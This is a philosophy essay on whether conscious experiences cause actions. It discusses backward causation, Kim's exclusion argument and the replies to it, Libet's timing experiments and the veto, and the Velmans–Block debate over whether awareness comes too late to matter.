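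Intervening is a way of causing something, so it cannot define causation for someone who has no idea of a cause. Some philosophers therefore prefer to explain causal direction by probabilities or by the transfer of energy, and others take causation to be a basic notion that nothing else explains. But intervention can still be used to test for causes, even if it cannot define them. For example, someone who has never thought about the nature of causes can find out which of two switches controls a lamp by flipping each one.

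### Could a cause come after its effect?

Once we separate causal direction from time, we can at least ask whether a cause could come after its effect. In 1954 the philosopher Michael Dummett argued that it could, and Antony Flew replied that the idea was a contradiction in terms.

In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), Dummett describes a tribe whose young men travel for two days, hunt lions for two days and take two days to return. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunt is over. An objector says the last two days of dancing are pointless, because if the men were brave the dancing is unnecessary, and if they were not it is too late. Dummett points out that the same reasoning would persuade people not to take shelter in an air raid, since either they will be killed, and shelter is useless, or they will not, and shelter is unnecessary. Nobody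 should accept this argument about the future, so it cannot show by itself that trying to bring about a past event is absurd.

Max Black raised a different objection, known as the bilking argument, in 1956. If a later event is supposed to cause an earlier one, we can wait for the earlier event and then prevent the later one. Suppose a magician predicts coin tosses so well that we suspect the tosses cause his predictions. Once he has said "heads", we can decide not to toss the coin. He has then made the prediction without a toss, so no toss caused it.

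One reply is that this argument applies only when someone intervenes. On other occasions the toss might still cause the prediction, just as an ordinary effect can have one cause today and another tomorrow. A second reply is that if backward causation is real, attempts to prevent the later event will always fail, perhaps because people cannot control the process. Dummett thought that the chief could keep his belief only by giving up the belief that he can find out whether the men were brave independently of whether he intends to dance.

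These replies make backward causation hard to rule out in principle. However, the first makes the supposed cause look dispensable, since the effect occurs without it whenever someone checks, and the second requires some unexplained obstacle that blocks every attempt. Backward causation also wouldn't allow anyone to change the past, because a later cause could only help to make the past what it was.

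Possible examples of an effect coming before its cause are mainly from quantum physics. In one experiment, physicists detected one of a pair of linked photons 8 nanoseconds before the other, and its behavior seemed to depend on how they later detected its partner. David Ellerman objects that this reading assumes the first photon was already in a definite state. Quantum theory predicts the results without that assumption, so the results are not clear evidence that the later measurement affected the past.

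### Could consciousness act backward in time?

Hameroff (2012), in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, proposes that a conscious intention can cause brain activity that came before it. He and the physicist Roger Penrose hold that moments of consciousness are quantum events in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Hameroff suggests that each event can send information backward in time. A conscious intention about 200 milliseconds before a movement could then have started the readiness potential several hundred milliseconds earlier, and the order Libet found would no longer be evidence against the intention causing the movement.

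The first of his three lines of evidence is Libet's work on sensations, but Libet's backward referral concerns when a sensation seems to have happened, so it does not require anything to travel into the past. *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton* (2022), a restatement of the theory, says that mainstream neuroscience rejected Libet's results because backward effects seemed impossible. There were better reasons to reject them, since ordinary delays and mistakes about when a sensation occurred can account for the same reports.

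The second line of evidence comes from parapsychology. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people correctly guessed 53.1 percent of the time which side of a screen an erotic picture would appear on, when chance would give 50. He made similar claims from eight other experiments. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, tried three times to repeat one of them, which had seemed to show that practice after a memory test improves the score on it. With 150 participants in all, they found no effect. Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016), in *Feeling the future*, responded by combining 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and concluded that the effect was real.

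Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) warn in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* that analyses of this kind can inherit biases from the original studies. They repeated the picture experiment with 26,483 people, using a procedure that both skeptics and supporters helped design.

| Study | Trials with erotic pictures | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
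| First | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Second | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Third | 217,800 | 50.07% |

In the first two studies, people did slightly worse than chance, the opposite of what Bem had found. In the third, the difference disappeared. Walleczek and colleagues think the second result was more plausibly a false positive. With this many trials, an effect as large as Bem's would have been obvious.

Hameroff's third line of evidence is the kind of photon experiment that Ellerman criticizes. Hameroff's theory also needs quantum links between microtubules in neurons across the brain, and its supporters acknowledge in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) that this feature "has yet to be proven".

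Black's argument suggests a more direct test. A researcher could watch for the start of the readiness potential and then interrupt people before they formed an intention to move. If the brain activity began and no intention followed, a later intention could not have caused it on that trial. Researchers cannot yet do this reliably, because the signal is hard to see on a single trial. But the stochastic accumulator model already explains the averaged signal without any influence from the future.

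There is thus no good evidence that a cause ever follows its effect, and even philosophers who think it possible rarely expect to find it in ordinary actions. Philosophers still disagree about whether a cause must come before its effect or can occur at the same time. The hot-stove cases require only that a cause never follow its effect. But anyone who denies that an experience caused a brain event because the two were simultaneous is relying on the disputed claim that a cause must come first.

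## If an experience and its neural basis are simultaneous, which does the causing?

If experiences depend on the brain, every experience has a neural basis at the moment it occurs. Suppose someone with a headache reaches for an aspirin. The headache and the brain event it depends on could each be the cause of the reaching, and neither came first. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that the brain event is the cause and the headache is not, unless the two are the same thing. His argument does not depend on measurements of timing, and it would apply even if every urge came well before the brain started to prepare a movement.

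### Kim's argument

Kim directed the argument against nonreductive physicalists, who hold that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones but are not identical to them. Nolan sets out the five principles that Kim attributed to them in his 2005 book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*.

| Principle | Claim |
|---|---|
| Supervenience | If someone has a mental property at time t, they also have a physical property at t that guarantees it |
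| Irreducibility | Mental properties are not identical to physical properties |
| Causal efficacy | Mental properties have both mental and physical effects |
| Closure | If a physical event has a cause at time t, it has a physical cause at t |
| Exclusion | No event has more than one sufficient cause at any given time, unless it is overdetermined |

A sufficient cause is enough to bring about its effect. An event is overdetermined if independent sufficient causes bring it about together, as when two members of a firing squad fatally shoot the victim at the same moment.

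Suppose Anna's headache makes her worry that she is ill. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The headache causes the worry.
2. The worry depends on a brain state, and whenever Anna is in that state she worries. So the headache causes the worry by causing that brain state.
3. The headache also depends on a brain state, which Anna is in while she has the headache. This first brain state guarantees the headache, and the headache is enough to bring about the second brain state, so the first brain state is enough too.
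4. The headache and the first brain state are not identical, by irreducibility.
5. They do not overdetermine the second brain state, so by exclusion only one of them can be its cause.
6. By closure, the second brain state has a physical cause at that time. So the first brain state is the cause, and the headache is not.

The first two steps are unnecessary when the effect is a bodily movement, which is already physical. Kim thought the argument showed that nonreductive physicalists should give up irreducibility, not that headaches have no effects. Dualists who accept closure and exclusion but keep irreducibility are left with epiphenomenalism.

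The closure and exclusion principles both apply to causes at a single time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* explains that Kim added "at any given time" to the exclusion principle so that it would not apply to causal chains. In a row of dominoes, the first and the fifth can each be enough to make the tenth fall, because the first acts through the fifth. A mental state and the brain state it depends on occur at the same time, so neither can be an earlier link in a chain that leads to the other.

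Kim's argument therefore applies to an experience whenever it occurs. If an urge came three seconds before a movement, ahead of any readiness potential, the argument from temporal order would not count against it. But the person's brain would also be in some state at that moment, and Kim would ask whether the urge or that state caused the movement. He would ask the same about an urge that came 200 milliseconds before the movement.

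The third step is open to question. Nolan imagines a man whose anger makes him punch a hole in a wall. The anger depends on a raised heart rate and other bodily states, but Nolan sees no reason why those states must also cause the punch. In *My brain made me do it*, List and Menzies (2017) prove something close to what Kim's argument requires. If the bodily states cannot occur without the anger, and the anger is enough for the punch, then the bodily states are enough too. But something can be enough for an outcome without causing it. For example, a man's taking a contraceptive pill is trivially enough for him not to become pregnant, but it does not cause him not to become pregnant.

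The main support for closure comes from the success of the sciences. Physicists have explained many kinds of events without needing a mental cause, and neuroscientists have had similar success with behavior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), arguments from the conservation of energy are less decisive than they seem. Conservation laws require only that total energy stay the same, and a soul might redistribute the brain's energy without adding any.

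### If the experience is the brain event

Kim's solution was to identify mental properties with physical ones. If the headache and the brain event are the same event, the reaching has only one cause, which people can describe in mental or physical terms, so there is no second cause to exclude.

Many philosophers reject this solution because creatures with very different brains seem able to share a mental state. A human and a shark may both be hungry for fish, although different neural activity underlies their hunger. If so, hunger for fish cannot be identical to the kind of neural activity that underlies it in humans.

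A more modest view is that each particular headache is identical to a particular brain event, even if headaches in general are not identical to any one kind of brain event. Thomas Kroedel argues in *Theories of the Mind and Theories of Causation*, a chapter of his book *Mental Causation*, that this does not explain enough. He adapts an example from the philosopher Ted Honderich, in which someone puts a 100-gram apple at 20 degrees Celsius on a scale and the display shows "100". If events that occupy the same place and time are one event, then the apple's having that weight is the same event as its having that temperature, so its having that temperature caused the display to show "100". Even if we accept that, the temperature doesn't explain why the display shows that number.

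Similarly, a headache could be a brain event that moves the hand, even though its painfulness does nothing to explain the movement. This view is property epiphenomenalism, which the example of the soprano's song illustrated. Identifying the headache with a brain event rules it out only if the painfulness is also physical.

### What a time lag would show

Identical events occur at the same time. On Kim's account, an event is an object's having a property at a time, so two descriptions pick out the same event only if the object, the property and the time are the same.

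An urge that occurs 200 milliseconds before a movement therefore cannot be the same event as the start of a readiness potential 550 milliseconds before the movement. But it could be identical to a brain event that occurs at the same time as the urge, such as activity in the stochastic accumulator crossing its threshold.

For a lag to challenge identity in general, researchers would have to show that everything in the brain on which an experience depends was in place before the experience began. Suppose they believed that activity lasting from 300 to 200 milliseconds before a movement was the neural basis of an urge, and then learned that the urge had lasted from 250 to 150 milliseconds before it. They would have been wrong about which activity was the basis, but other activity might match the urge exactly. They would also need to date the urge far more accurately than people can with a clock.

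If researchers found that experiences always come after the brain events that produce them, this would also count against supervenience as Kim defined it, because his definition pairs each mental property with a physical property at the same time. The finding would favor a dualism in which brain events cause experiences that follow a moment later. Kim's rival cause would remain, because closure implies that if the late experience caused a movement, the movement would also have a physical cause at the time of the experience.

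Honderich and Libet disagreed in the 1980s about whether Libet's backward referral puts the experience of a touch and its neural basis at different times. If the experience occurred at the earlier time people report, it would come before the brain activity that Libet thought necessary for it, and any theory that pairs an experience with a simultaneous brain event would be false. Honderich objected that Libet's hypothesis doesn't have this consequence, because on that hypothesis the experience arises late, along with the brain activity that produces it, and only seems to have occurred earlier.

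Libet agreed with Honderich that misdating an experience does not change when it occurred, but he still saw a difficulty for identity theories. Honderich had the stronger argument because of this point.

### The exact pattern or the intention?

Another reply to Kim relies on the difference-making view of causes. List and Menzies illustrate it with a flask that breaks when the water in it boils. The exact motion of every molecule at that moment was enough to break the flask. But if the molecules had moved slightly differently and the water had still boiled, the flask would have broken anyway. If the water had not boiled, the flask would have survived. They conclude that the boiling made the difference, not the exact motion of the molecules.

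They think the same is true of intentions. In a made-up example, any of neural firing patterns 1 to 100 can underlie an intention to press the left button, and any of patterns 101 to 200 can underlie an intention to press the right one. On one trial, the person's brain has pattern 37, and they press the left button.

| What we imagine missing | What would probably have been there instead | Button pressed |
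|---|---|---|
| Pattern 37 | Pattern 36 or 38, with the same intention | Left |
| The intention to press left | One of patterns 101 to 200 | Right |

Pattern 37 was enough for the left press, but the person would still have pressed left without that exact pattern, and would not have done so without the intention. By this test, the intention caused the left press and the exact pattern did not. Kim's exclusion principle is then false, because an event can have both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental cause at the same time. The philosopher James Woodward made a similar argument in 2008, using recordings from monkeys planning to reach for a target, in which many different firing patterns went with the same planned reach.

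List and Menzies add that the intention alone is the difference-maker only if the action does not depend on the intention's exact neural form. If pattern 38 had led to a right press, pattern 37 would have made a difference. Experiments are needed to determine whether brains meet this condition, and the answer might vary from one kind of action to another.

The test may favor broad descriptions over detailed ones, rather than mental causes over physical ones. A neuroscientist could define a physical property that a brain has whenever it is in any of patterns 1 to 100, and that property would pass the test exactly as the intention does. In *From Neuroscience to Law* (2020), Tuomas Pernu and Nadine Elzein mention an argument of this general kind, that the mental and the neural may turn out to be identical even if causing means making a difference.

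They also point out that the result may depend on how one describes the effect. Pattern 37 might have made the finger move at exactly 40 millimeters a second, while pattern 38 would have made it move at 41. The exact pattern would then cause the exact movement, and the intention would cause the left press. Mental and physical causes would form two separate lines, which is closer to parallelism, the view that mind and body run side by side without affecting each other.

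The test also helps less with experiences than with intentions. A dualist who believes that headaches are by-products of brain states would say that in the nearest situation without the headache, the brain state is still there and the hand still moves. List and Menzies avoid this objection by assuming that a mental state must be present whenever its physical basis is, but a dualist denies this.

### Removing the experience and keeping its basis

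People who doubt that experiences are causes often ask what an experience adds once its neural basis is in place. The obvious test would be to remove the experience, keep the basis and see whether the movement still occurs. In 2007 the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued that demanding such a test is confused.

They modeled their account of epiphenomenalism on August Weismann's experiments on heredity. Weismann cut off the tails of mice for several generations, and their offspring still grew normal tails. He had changed the parents' bodies without changing the hereditary material that shapes both the parents' tails and the offspring's. The right way to show that something is a by-product is to hold the possible common cause fixed, change the supposed by-product, and see whether the effect changes.

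According to Shapiro and Sober, a neural basis is the state that having the experience consists in, at least on that occasion, rather than an earlier common cause that produces it. Nobody could therefore hold the neural basis fixed while changing the experience. Asking what the experience adds is then like asking what boiling adds once we have fixed the motion of every molecule in the flask.

*The Exclusion Problem*, another chapter of Kroedel's book, makes a related point about conditionals. For a nonreductive physicalist, a headache's neural basis cannot occur without the headache, so the conditional "If the basis had occurred without the headache, the hand would still have moved" starts from an impossibility. On the usual logic of such conditionals, it is true, but so is "If the basis had occurred without the headache, the hand would not have moved". We therefore can't learn anything about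 the headache's effects from either.

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner replied in 2009 that Shapiro and Sober's argument does not show that experiences cause anything, at least on Woodward's theory of causation, which they relied on. On that theory, one event causes another only if someone could change the second by intervening on the first, without also affecting the second by a route that bypasses the first. But any change to an experience also changes its neural basis, which leads to the movement. The basis is not an effect of the experience, so this route bypasses the experience. No change to an experience can therefore count as an intervention, so on this theory the experience causes nothing.

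Woodward later answered that the definition should make an exception for states that depend on one another in this way, because the rule against other routes was meant for separate causes. Baumgartner objected that the evidence would then look the same whether or not the experience was a cause. Whenever the experience changed, its neural basis would change too, so an epiphenomenalist would expect the same movements.

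If the neural basis guarantees the experience, as physicalists believe, it makes no sense to ask what the experience adds while its basis is held fixed. But an experimenter who changes both together has not shown that the experience is a cause. If dualism is true, the experience and its basis are separate, so someone could in principle have the same brain state without the experience. It then makes sense to ask what the experience adds, even if nobody can test the answer.

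### Keeping the past fixed

Kroedel defends mental causation with the principle that if one event occurs later than another and would not have occurred without it, the earlier event caused the later one. He offers this only as a sufficient condition for causation.

Suppose a woman has a headache, and then her hand moves toward an aspirin. If she had not had the headache, she would not have been in any of the brain states that guarantee a headache, and without any of those states her hand would not have moved. So her hand would not have moved without the headache, and since the movement came later, the headache caused it.

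This reasoning must not imply that a falling barometer causes the storm that follows. Kroedel uses the order of events twice to prevent this. First, he applies the principle only to effects that come later, so the barometer cannot cause the earlier drop in air pressure. Second, when he imagines that the barometer did not fall, he keeps everything the same until just before the fall and supposes that a small fault stopped the needle. The pressure has still dropped, so the storm still comes, and the barometer is not a cause of it.

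Keeping the past fixed gives a different result for a headache, because its neural basis occurs at the same time and so does not have to be held fixed when we imagine the headache gone. Kroedel extends his defense to a form of dualism on which the laws linking brain states to experiences are harder to break than the ordinary laws of physics. On this view, if the headache were absent, its brain state would be absent too, and the hand would not move.

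For this dualist, even a very short lag would matter. If the headache came a hundredth of a second after its brain state, we would hold the brain state fixed when we imagined the headache gone, because the brain state would already be in the past. The hand would still move, so the headache would be a by-product, like the barometer. Kroedel assumes that the laws linking brain and mind involve no delay.

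An epiphenomenalist could fairly object that whether an experience has effects should not depend on a timing difference of a hundredth of a second. If a brain state produces both the headache and the movement, it is hard to see how the headache could become a cause merely by occurring sooner. Nolan also rejects Kroedel's condition, arguing that some conditionals satisfy it without describing causes.

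### Two causes without a coincidence

Kroedel also thinks that Kim's exclusion principle is false as it stands. Suppose a jury of two must agree to convict, both jurors vote to convict at the same moment, and the defendant goes to jail. Each vote was a cause of the imprisonment, because the defendant would have gone free without it. But the imprisonment was not overdetermined, because neither vote would have been enough on its own.

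Kim's defenders could limit the principle to cases in which one cause is mental and the other physical. Kroedel therefore asks whether the hand would still have moved if the woman had had the headache without its usual brain state. Some other basis would have had to replace that state, perhaps a kind of nerve fiber that occurs only in octopuses. Putting such fibers into a human brain would be very disruptive, and they might not connect to the parts that move the hand. If the hand might not have moved, the movement was not overdetermined. This is compatible with List and Menzies, who imagine a slightly different firing pattern rather than a different kind of nerve.

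Kroedel admits that this argument depends on how easily other neural bases could replace the usual one. His fallback position, that overdetermining the movement would be harmless, is more convincing. Overdetermination sounds alarming because it brings to mind a firing squad, where two independent processes happen to produce the same result. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if this happened whenever someone acted on a headache. But a headache and its neural basis are not independent, so there is no coincidence to explain.

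### Dualists who use Libet's results

Some dualists think a nonphysical mind can affect the brain without breaking the laws of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two of them, E. J. Lowe and Sophie Gibb, have appealed to work by Libet that others use to argue against conscious causes. In their models, the mind neither changes the amount of energy in the brain nor redistributes it.

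Lowe proposed that mental events cause facts about how physical events are causally related, rather than causing the physical events themselves. For example, a decision might cause it to be the case that a set of brain events leads to one movement of the arm and not to something else. If this is right, a decision does not have to start the brain activity that leads to a movement, so finding that the activity began before the decision is no objection. Kroedel calls this a second-best solution even if it can be made to work, because most people want to know how a decision causes the movement itself.

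Gibb's model relies on double prevention, in which one event prevents another from preventing a third. In Mele's firecracker example, someone might be about to stamp out the burning fuse until a friend holds them back. The friend helps bring about the explosion without touching the fuse or adding to the flame. On Gibb's model, a mental event similarly prevents something that would have stopped brain activity already under way, so the activity goes on to produce a movement. This fits Libet's order of events well, because the brain activity begins first and the decision comes while it is under way.

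But stopping a brain event is itself a way of affecting the brain. In the fuse example, the friend has to physically restrain the person about to stamp on the fuse. Gibb needs to explain how something nonphysical could prevent a neuron from firing without changing anything physical.

According to Closer To Truth, Libet came to believe that the brain produces a nonphysical "conscious mental field" that may have effects of its own. He therefore faced much the same difficulty as the dualists who cite him.

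### Causes at two levels

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, reject the idea that physics itself supports causal closure. They argue that physical laws describe how one state of a system follows another without identifying any state as a cause or an effect. Identifying causes and effects also requires information about what would change if someone intervened. They conclude that a complete physical description of the brain can coexist with a causal description that includes mental causes.

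Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's own example of such a description is the Dual-Laws Model, which divides a system into two levels made of the same physical parts. The lower level consists of the parts themselves, such as neurons. The upper level consists of broader quantities that describe many parts at once, and it follows its own laws. A feedback mechanism lets the upper level influence the lower one, which they call mental causation. They think Kim overlooked it because he had in mind a single overall state that the parts determine, not a whole level with its own laws. Without its causal arrows, the model describes an ordinary physical system in which each state follows from the last, so it requires no extra forces.

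Suppose a group of neurons has a mechanism that compares their average firing rate with a target and adjusts individual neurons to keep the average there. The average seems to influence the neurons. Kim could reply that the mechanism also consists of neurons, and that the state of all the neurons at one moment is enough to determine what each does next. Feedback also takes time, so the average at one moment affects individual neurons slightly later. This is a chain of causes rather than a whole acting on its parts at the same instant.

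The model illustrates how a broad property of a system can have a definite place in a theory of how the system behaves. But Ohmura and Kuniyoshi take no position on felt qualities considered by themselves, so they leave open whether how a pain feels has any effect.

### Is the timing challenge a separate threat?

Elzein (2020), in *Free Will & Empirical Arguments for Epiphenomenalism*, asks whether experiments like Libet's reveal a threat that Kim's argument does not. She finds an important difference in scope. The experiments bear at most on whether awareness helps cause choices, and they give no reason to doubt that choices cause actions. Kim's argument, if sound, applies to everything mental that is not physical, including beliefs and desires.

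Like Nahmias, Elzein thinks the order Libet found should trouble mainly people who believe, as Descartes did, that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. She suspects that many neuroscientists find the results alarming because Descartes's picture still influences them, even though they officially reject it.

List and Menzies argue that many neuroscientists' claims about free will rely on Kim's reasoning. They quote the writer Sam Harris, who said that his choice of coffee over tea was "made for me by events in my brain". Brain events may well have produced the choice, but to conclude that Harris's own intention did nothing, we must also assume that a neural cause excludes a mental one. This assumption is the exclusion principle, and an experiment on timing provides no evidence for it.

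Pernu and Elzein warn against a similar mistake in interpreting brain scans. Physicalists expect every mental state to have a neural counterpart, so finding one does not show that the brain rather than the mind caused a person's behavior. The neural basis may not cause the mental state, just as the bricks of a house do not cause the house. They contrast this with a man who developed sexual urges toward children while a tumor was growing in his brain. The urges went away when surgeons removed the tumor and came back when it regrew. The tumor is a good candidate for a cause because it altered his mental states and was separate from their neural basis.

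Whether the timing challenge is separate from Kim's therefore depends on how the early brain activity leads to the movement. If it does so through the intention, or through the brain event on which the intention depends, the timing adds nothing to Kim's argument, and only something like the exclusion principle could show that the intention was not a cause. If the early activity bypasses both, as Wegner's theory implies, the challenge is separate. It would remain even if every reply to Kim succeeded, because an intention that is identical to a brain event still doesn't cause the movement if that event is not on the causal path to it.

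## What can an experience still affect when it comes late?

An experience that comes too late to cause one event may still come early enough to affect another. The pain of touching a hot stove comes after the hand pulls away, so it does not cause that movement, but it comes before the person turns on the cold tap or tells anyone what happened. Someone who thinks experiences come too late to cause anything therefore has to explain why they do not affect what happens next.

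### Is awareness always the last step?

The psychologist Velmans (1991), in *Is Human Information Processing Conscious?*, made the most general case that experience comes late. He reviewed experiments on perception, learning, memory and the control of movement, and concluded that people become conscious of the results of mental processing only after the brain has produced them.

One of his examples is silent reading. Suppose someone reads that a forest ranger would not permit visitors to enter a park without a permit. In the reader's inner voice, the verb "permit" is stressed on the second syllable and the noun on the first. Getting this right requires working out the sentence's grammar and meaning, but the reader is aware only of the finished inner speech. Speaking is similar, since people often find out exactly what they want to say by saying it.

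Velmans also cites experiments in which Anne Treisman asked bilingual people to repeat aloud an English message heard in one ear while a French translation played in the other. Just over half never noticed that the messages had the same meaning. But the better people's French was, the harder they found it to ignore the translation, and they often slipped into a mixture of the two languages. Velmans takes this as evidence that the brain can analyze whole phrases a person is not attending to.

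In *Consciousness From a First-Person Perspective* (1991), his reply to critics, Velmans repeats that people may call a process conscious because they are aware of the process itself or only of its results. He says neither shows that the awareness helps carry out the process, and argues that the awareness cannot help because it comes afterwards.

The result of a process cannot help to produce itself, but it can contribute to the next process. For example, a speaker who means "Thursday" may say "Tuesday", hear the mistake and correct it. Her awareness of the wrong word comes too late to prevent the mistake, but it can still prompt the correction.

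Velmans would say that focal attention made the correction. Focal attention combines new information with what a person knows and wants, and makes the result available to the rest of the system. He thinks it also produces the awareness, which then contributes nothing itself. This reply no longer depends on the awareness coming too late, because the person became aware of the mistake before correcting it. Velmans therefore needs evidence that attention would have led to the correction without the awareness. He accepts that such evidence is hard to get, since disrupting consciousness usually disrupts attention too.

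Velmans denies that he is an epiphenomenalist. He thinks consciousness seems to have no effects when a scientist studies someone from outside, but clearly has effects from the person's own point of view. He also thinks a complete psychology needs both accounts. His critics mostly objected to the first.

### Helpful without being necessary

In *Evidence against epiphenomenalism*, Block replied that Velmans had shown at most that the brain can do certain things without phenomenal consciousness. Consciousness might still help when it is present. A business degree often helps people get rich, though nobody needs one to do so. The heart pumps our blood, even though blood vessels that squeezed blood along by themselves could replace it.

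Mangan (1991), in *Epi-arguments for epiphenomenalism*, made the same objection, noting that a tiger can kill with its teeth or its claws. He added that unconscious systems normally support conscious activity and might take over when an unusual experiment prevents consciousness from playing its usual role. If so, people could manage without consciousness in the laboratory but still rely on it elsewhere.

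Mathieson applies the same objection to the psychologist Ran Hassin's more recent claim that unconscious processes can perform every basic high-level function that conscious ones can. Hassin denies that his claim supports epiphenomenalism.

Velmans replied that a counterexample would have to show that consciousness enters into the processing, and that no purely neural explanation of what it does is simpler. The second condition is too strict. If an experience is a brain event, a neuroscientist can describe everything it does in neural terms, but that does not make the experience a by-product.

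Mangan also complained that Velmans's examples were too simple. He said that the sentence about the forest ranger was "not exactly Proust" and that understanding it is nothing like planning an escape from prison. Velmans answered that people follow long and complex arguments without being aware of how they understand them. He added that greater complexity would make no difference if consciousness plays no part in processing, but that is the point in dispute. His answer is reasonable for reading but less convincing for planning, in which someone thinks of a step, notices a problem with it and tries another.

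Block proposed a test. He imagined an executive system that controls reasoning, deliberate action and speech, and compared two ways it might be connected to consciousness.

| Model | Path of information | Does phenomenal consciousness have effects? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | specialized systems → phenomenal consciousness → executive system | Yes |
| 2 | specialized systems → executive system → phenomenal consciousness | No |

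If the first model is right, information from the specialized systems, such as those that recognize words, never reaches the executive system without becoming conscious. Block argued that none of Velmans's cases is a plausible counterexample. Patients with blindsight, for example, can guess correctly about things they cannot see, but Block knew of none who had learned to use that information spontaneously and say, "I somehow know that there is a cup on the left".

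Velmans's best counterexample was an experiment by Nissen and Bullemer in which patients with amnesia learned a sequence that required their attention, though they did not report noticing any pattern. Block objected that the patients might have noticed the pattern briefly and then forgotten it. Velmans replied that healthy young adults had also learned the sequence without being aware of it. But the psychologist Richard Carlson pointed out that people in such experiments sometimes know fragments of the pattern, which might be enough to improve their performance.

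Velmans and Block also disagreed about solutions that come to people after they have slept on a problem. Velmans thought the executive system must receive information during sleep without consciousness of it. Block's model does not rule out such solutions, because it allows the executive system to work unconsciously on information it already has. A person who wakes with a solution has usually thought about the problem consciously the day before.

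Block admitted that the evidence gives little support to any theory, and one clear case of unconscious information controlling deliberate action would count against his first model. The comparison is still useful because both models place consciousness after the specialized processing, so the finding that people become aware of a word only after recognizing it cannot help us choose between them.

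### Stopping a movement

Libet argued that awareness came early enough for people to veto a movement or let it go ahead. By his corrected estimate, they became aware of the urge to move about 150 milliseconds before the muscle became active. He later estimated that only about 100 milliseconds were usable, because the motor cortex needs the last 50 to activate the spinal nerve cells that drive the muscle.

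Velmans objected that if unconscious brain activity comes before the urge, it presumably also comes before the decision to veto it. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a free veto must have no unconscious causes, but it is a weak reason to think the veto has no effect, because a decision with earlier causes in the brain can still stop a hand. Libet wrote that no experiment had excluded or proved a causal role for consciousness at this point, and Velmans agreed.

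Timing would also be a problem for the veto if people prepared one as slowly as they prepare a spontaneous movement, but there is little reason to believe they do. Preparing the veto would then take about 350 milliseconds, the gap Libet found before the urge. If the veto had to be complete 50 milliseconds before the movement, preparation would have to begin 400 milliseconds before the movement, which is 250 milliseconds before the person becomes aware of the urge. The veto could not then be a response to that awareness.

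Schleim (2026), in *Free will beyond confusion*, cites an experiment by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) that gives a better idea of how late people can stop. Participants earned points by pressing a button while a computer trained to detect readiness potentials monitored their brain activity and showed a stop signal when one arose. People could cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before it would have begun. After this point of no return, they started to move even though they had seen the signal.

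In a typical series of Libet's trials, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. If the same limit of about 200 milliseconds before movement applied there, people could have canceled the movement during roughly the first 350 milliseconds of the build-up. Schleim points out that Libet called this early stage "initiation" and allowed that a person might not go on to make the movement.

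The experiment gives less support to the idea that people veto urges after noticing them. Libet's students reported noticing the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, right at the point of no return, and his corrected time falls after that point. If people needed as much time to respond to an urge as to a stop signal, most of them would notice the urge too late to stop. But people need time to see and understand a signal, and they may be able to respond to an urge more quickly. The reported times also come only from urges that led to movements. Libet's students may have become aware of the urges they said they had abandoned at an earlier stage of preparation, when there was still time to stop.

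The participants in the stopping experiment responded to a signal from a computer, so the result does not show that people can cancel a movement on their own initiative. It also does not show that consciously seeing the signal stopped them, because the brain might have detected the signal and stopped the movement before they became aware of it. To test whether awareness matters, researchers would have to compare signals that people noticed with similar signals that they did not.

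Schleim thinks this kind of control matters more for responsibility than whether unconscious activity comes first. For example, someone may feel a desire to pour a glass of juice over another person's sweater but not do it. He thinks we would have to rethink responsibility if unconscious brain activity forced people to do things they had no chance to consciously object to.

### The rest of a longer action

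Most actions last longer than a flick of the wrist. Suppose a man reaches for a full teapot, the pot slips in his hand, and he steadies it and pours a cup of tea. In the timeline below, the times of the readiness potential and the urge come from Libet's typical series, and the other times are made up. The timeline also assumes that a touch or a sight takes half a second to reach awareness. Libet inferred this delay from weak artificial stimulation, and it is probably much too long for ordinary sensations, so the assumption favors those who think experience is late.

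| Time from start of movement (seconds) | What happens | Which of his experiences came early enough to affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | The readiness potential begins | None of those listed here |
| −0.2 | He becomes aware of an urge to reach for the pot | – |
| 0 | His arm starts to move | The urge |
| 1.5 | The pot slips | The urge |
| 1.6 | His grip tightens | The urge |
| 2.0 | He feels the slip | – |
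| 2.5 | He steadies the pot with his other hand | The urge and the feeling of the slip |
| 3.0 | He starts to pour | The urge and the feeling of the slip |
| 6.0 | The tea comes close to the rim | The urge and the feeling of the slip |
| 6.5 | He sees that the cup is nearly full | – |
| 7.0 | He tilts the pot back | The urge, the feeling of the slip and the sight of the full cup |

He felt the slip too late for the feeling to have tightened his grip. But he felt it half a second before he used his other hand, and he saw that the cup was full half a second before he stopped pouring. If sensations reach awareness faster than assumed here, both gaps were longer.

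The readiness potential came before the pot slipped, so it could not have determined how he would deal with the slip. He must have used his other hand partly because of something that happened after the slip, such as the signals from his skin or the feeling they produced. The argument that early brain activity fixes the outcome therefore applies, at most, to the start of the action.

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested that awareness might control movements the way a program written in a high-level language controls a computer, without giving the person any access to the details. Velmans replied that a program's instructions have to come before the operations they control, whereas what enters consciousness is the result of processing. But something can be both the result of one process and an instruction for another. The man felt the slip after his brain had processed the signals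 from his hand and before he moved his other hand.

The feeling came in time to have an effect, but this does not prove that it had one. The timeline would be the same if the signals from his skin had caused the feeling and, by a separate route, the movement of his other hand.

### Learning, memory and later choices

An experience's lateness matters least for effects that come days or years afterwards. Someone who burned a hand last week may avoid the stove today, and the pain clearly came before this caution. An epiphenomenalist has to say that the pain was a by-product of whatever made the person cautious.

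Robinson sketches an account of this kind in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some brain events belong to a reward system, which makes an animal more or less likely to repeat whatever led to them. On his account, pleasure is the conscious effect of these events when they encourage repetition, and one could explain displeasure in the same way. The person would then learn to avoid the stove because of the brain events, and the unpleasant feeling would accompany this learning without contributing to it.

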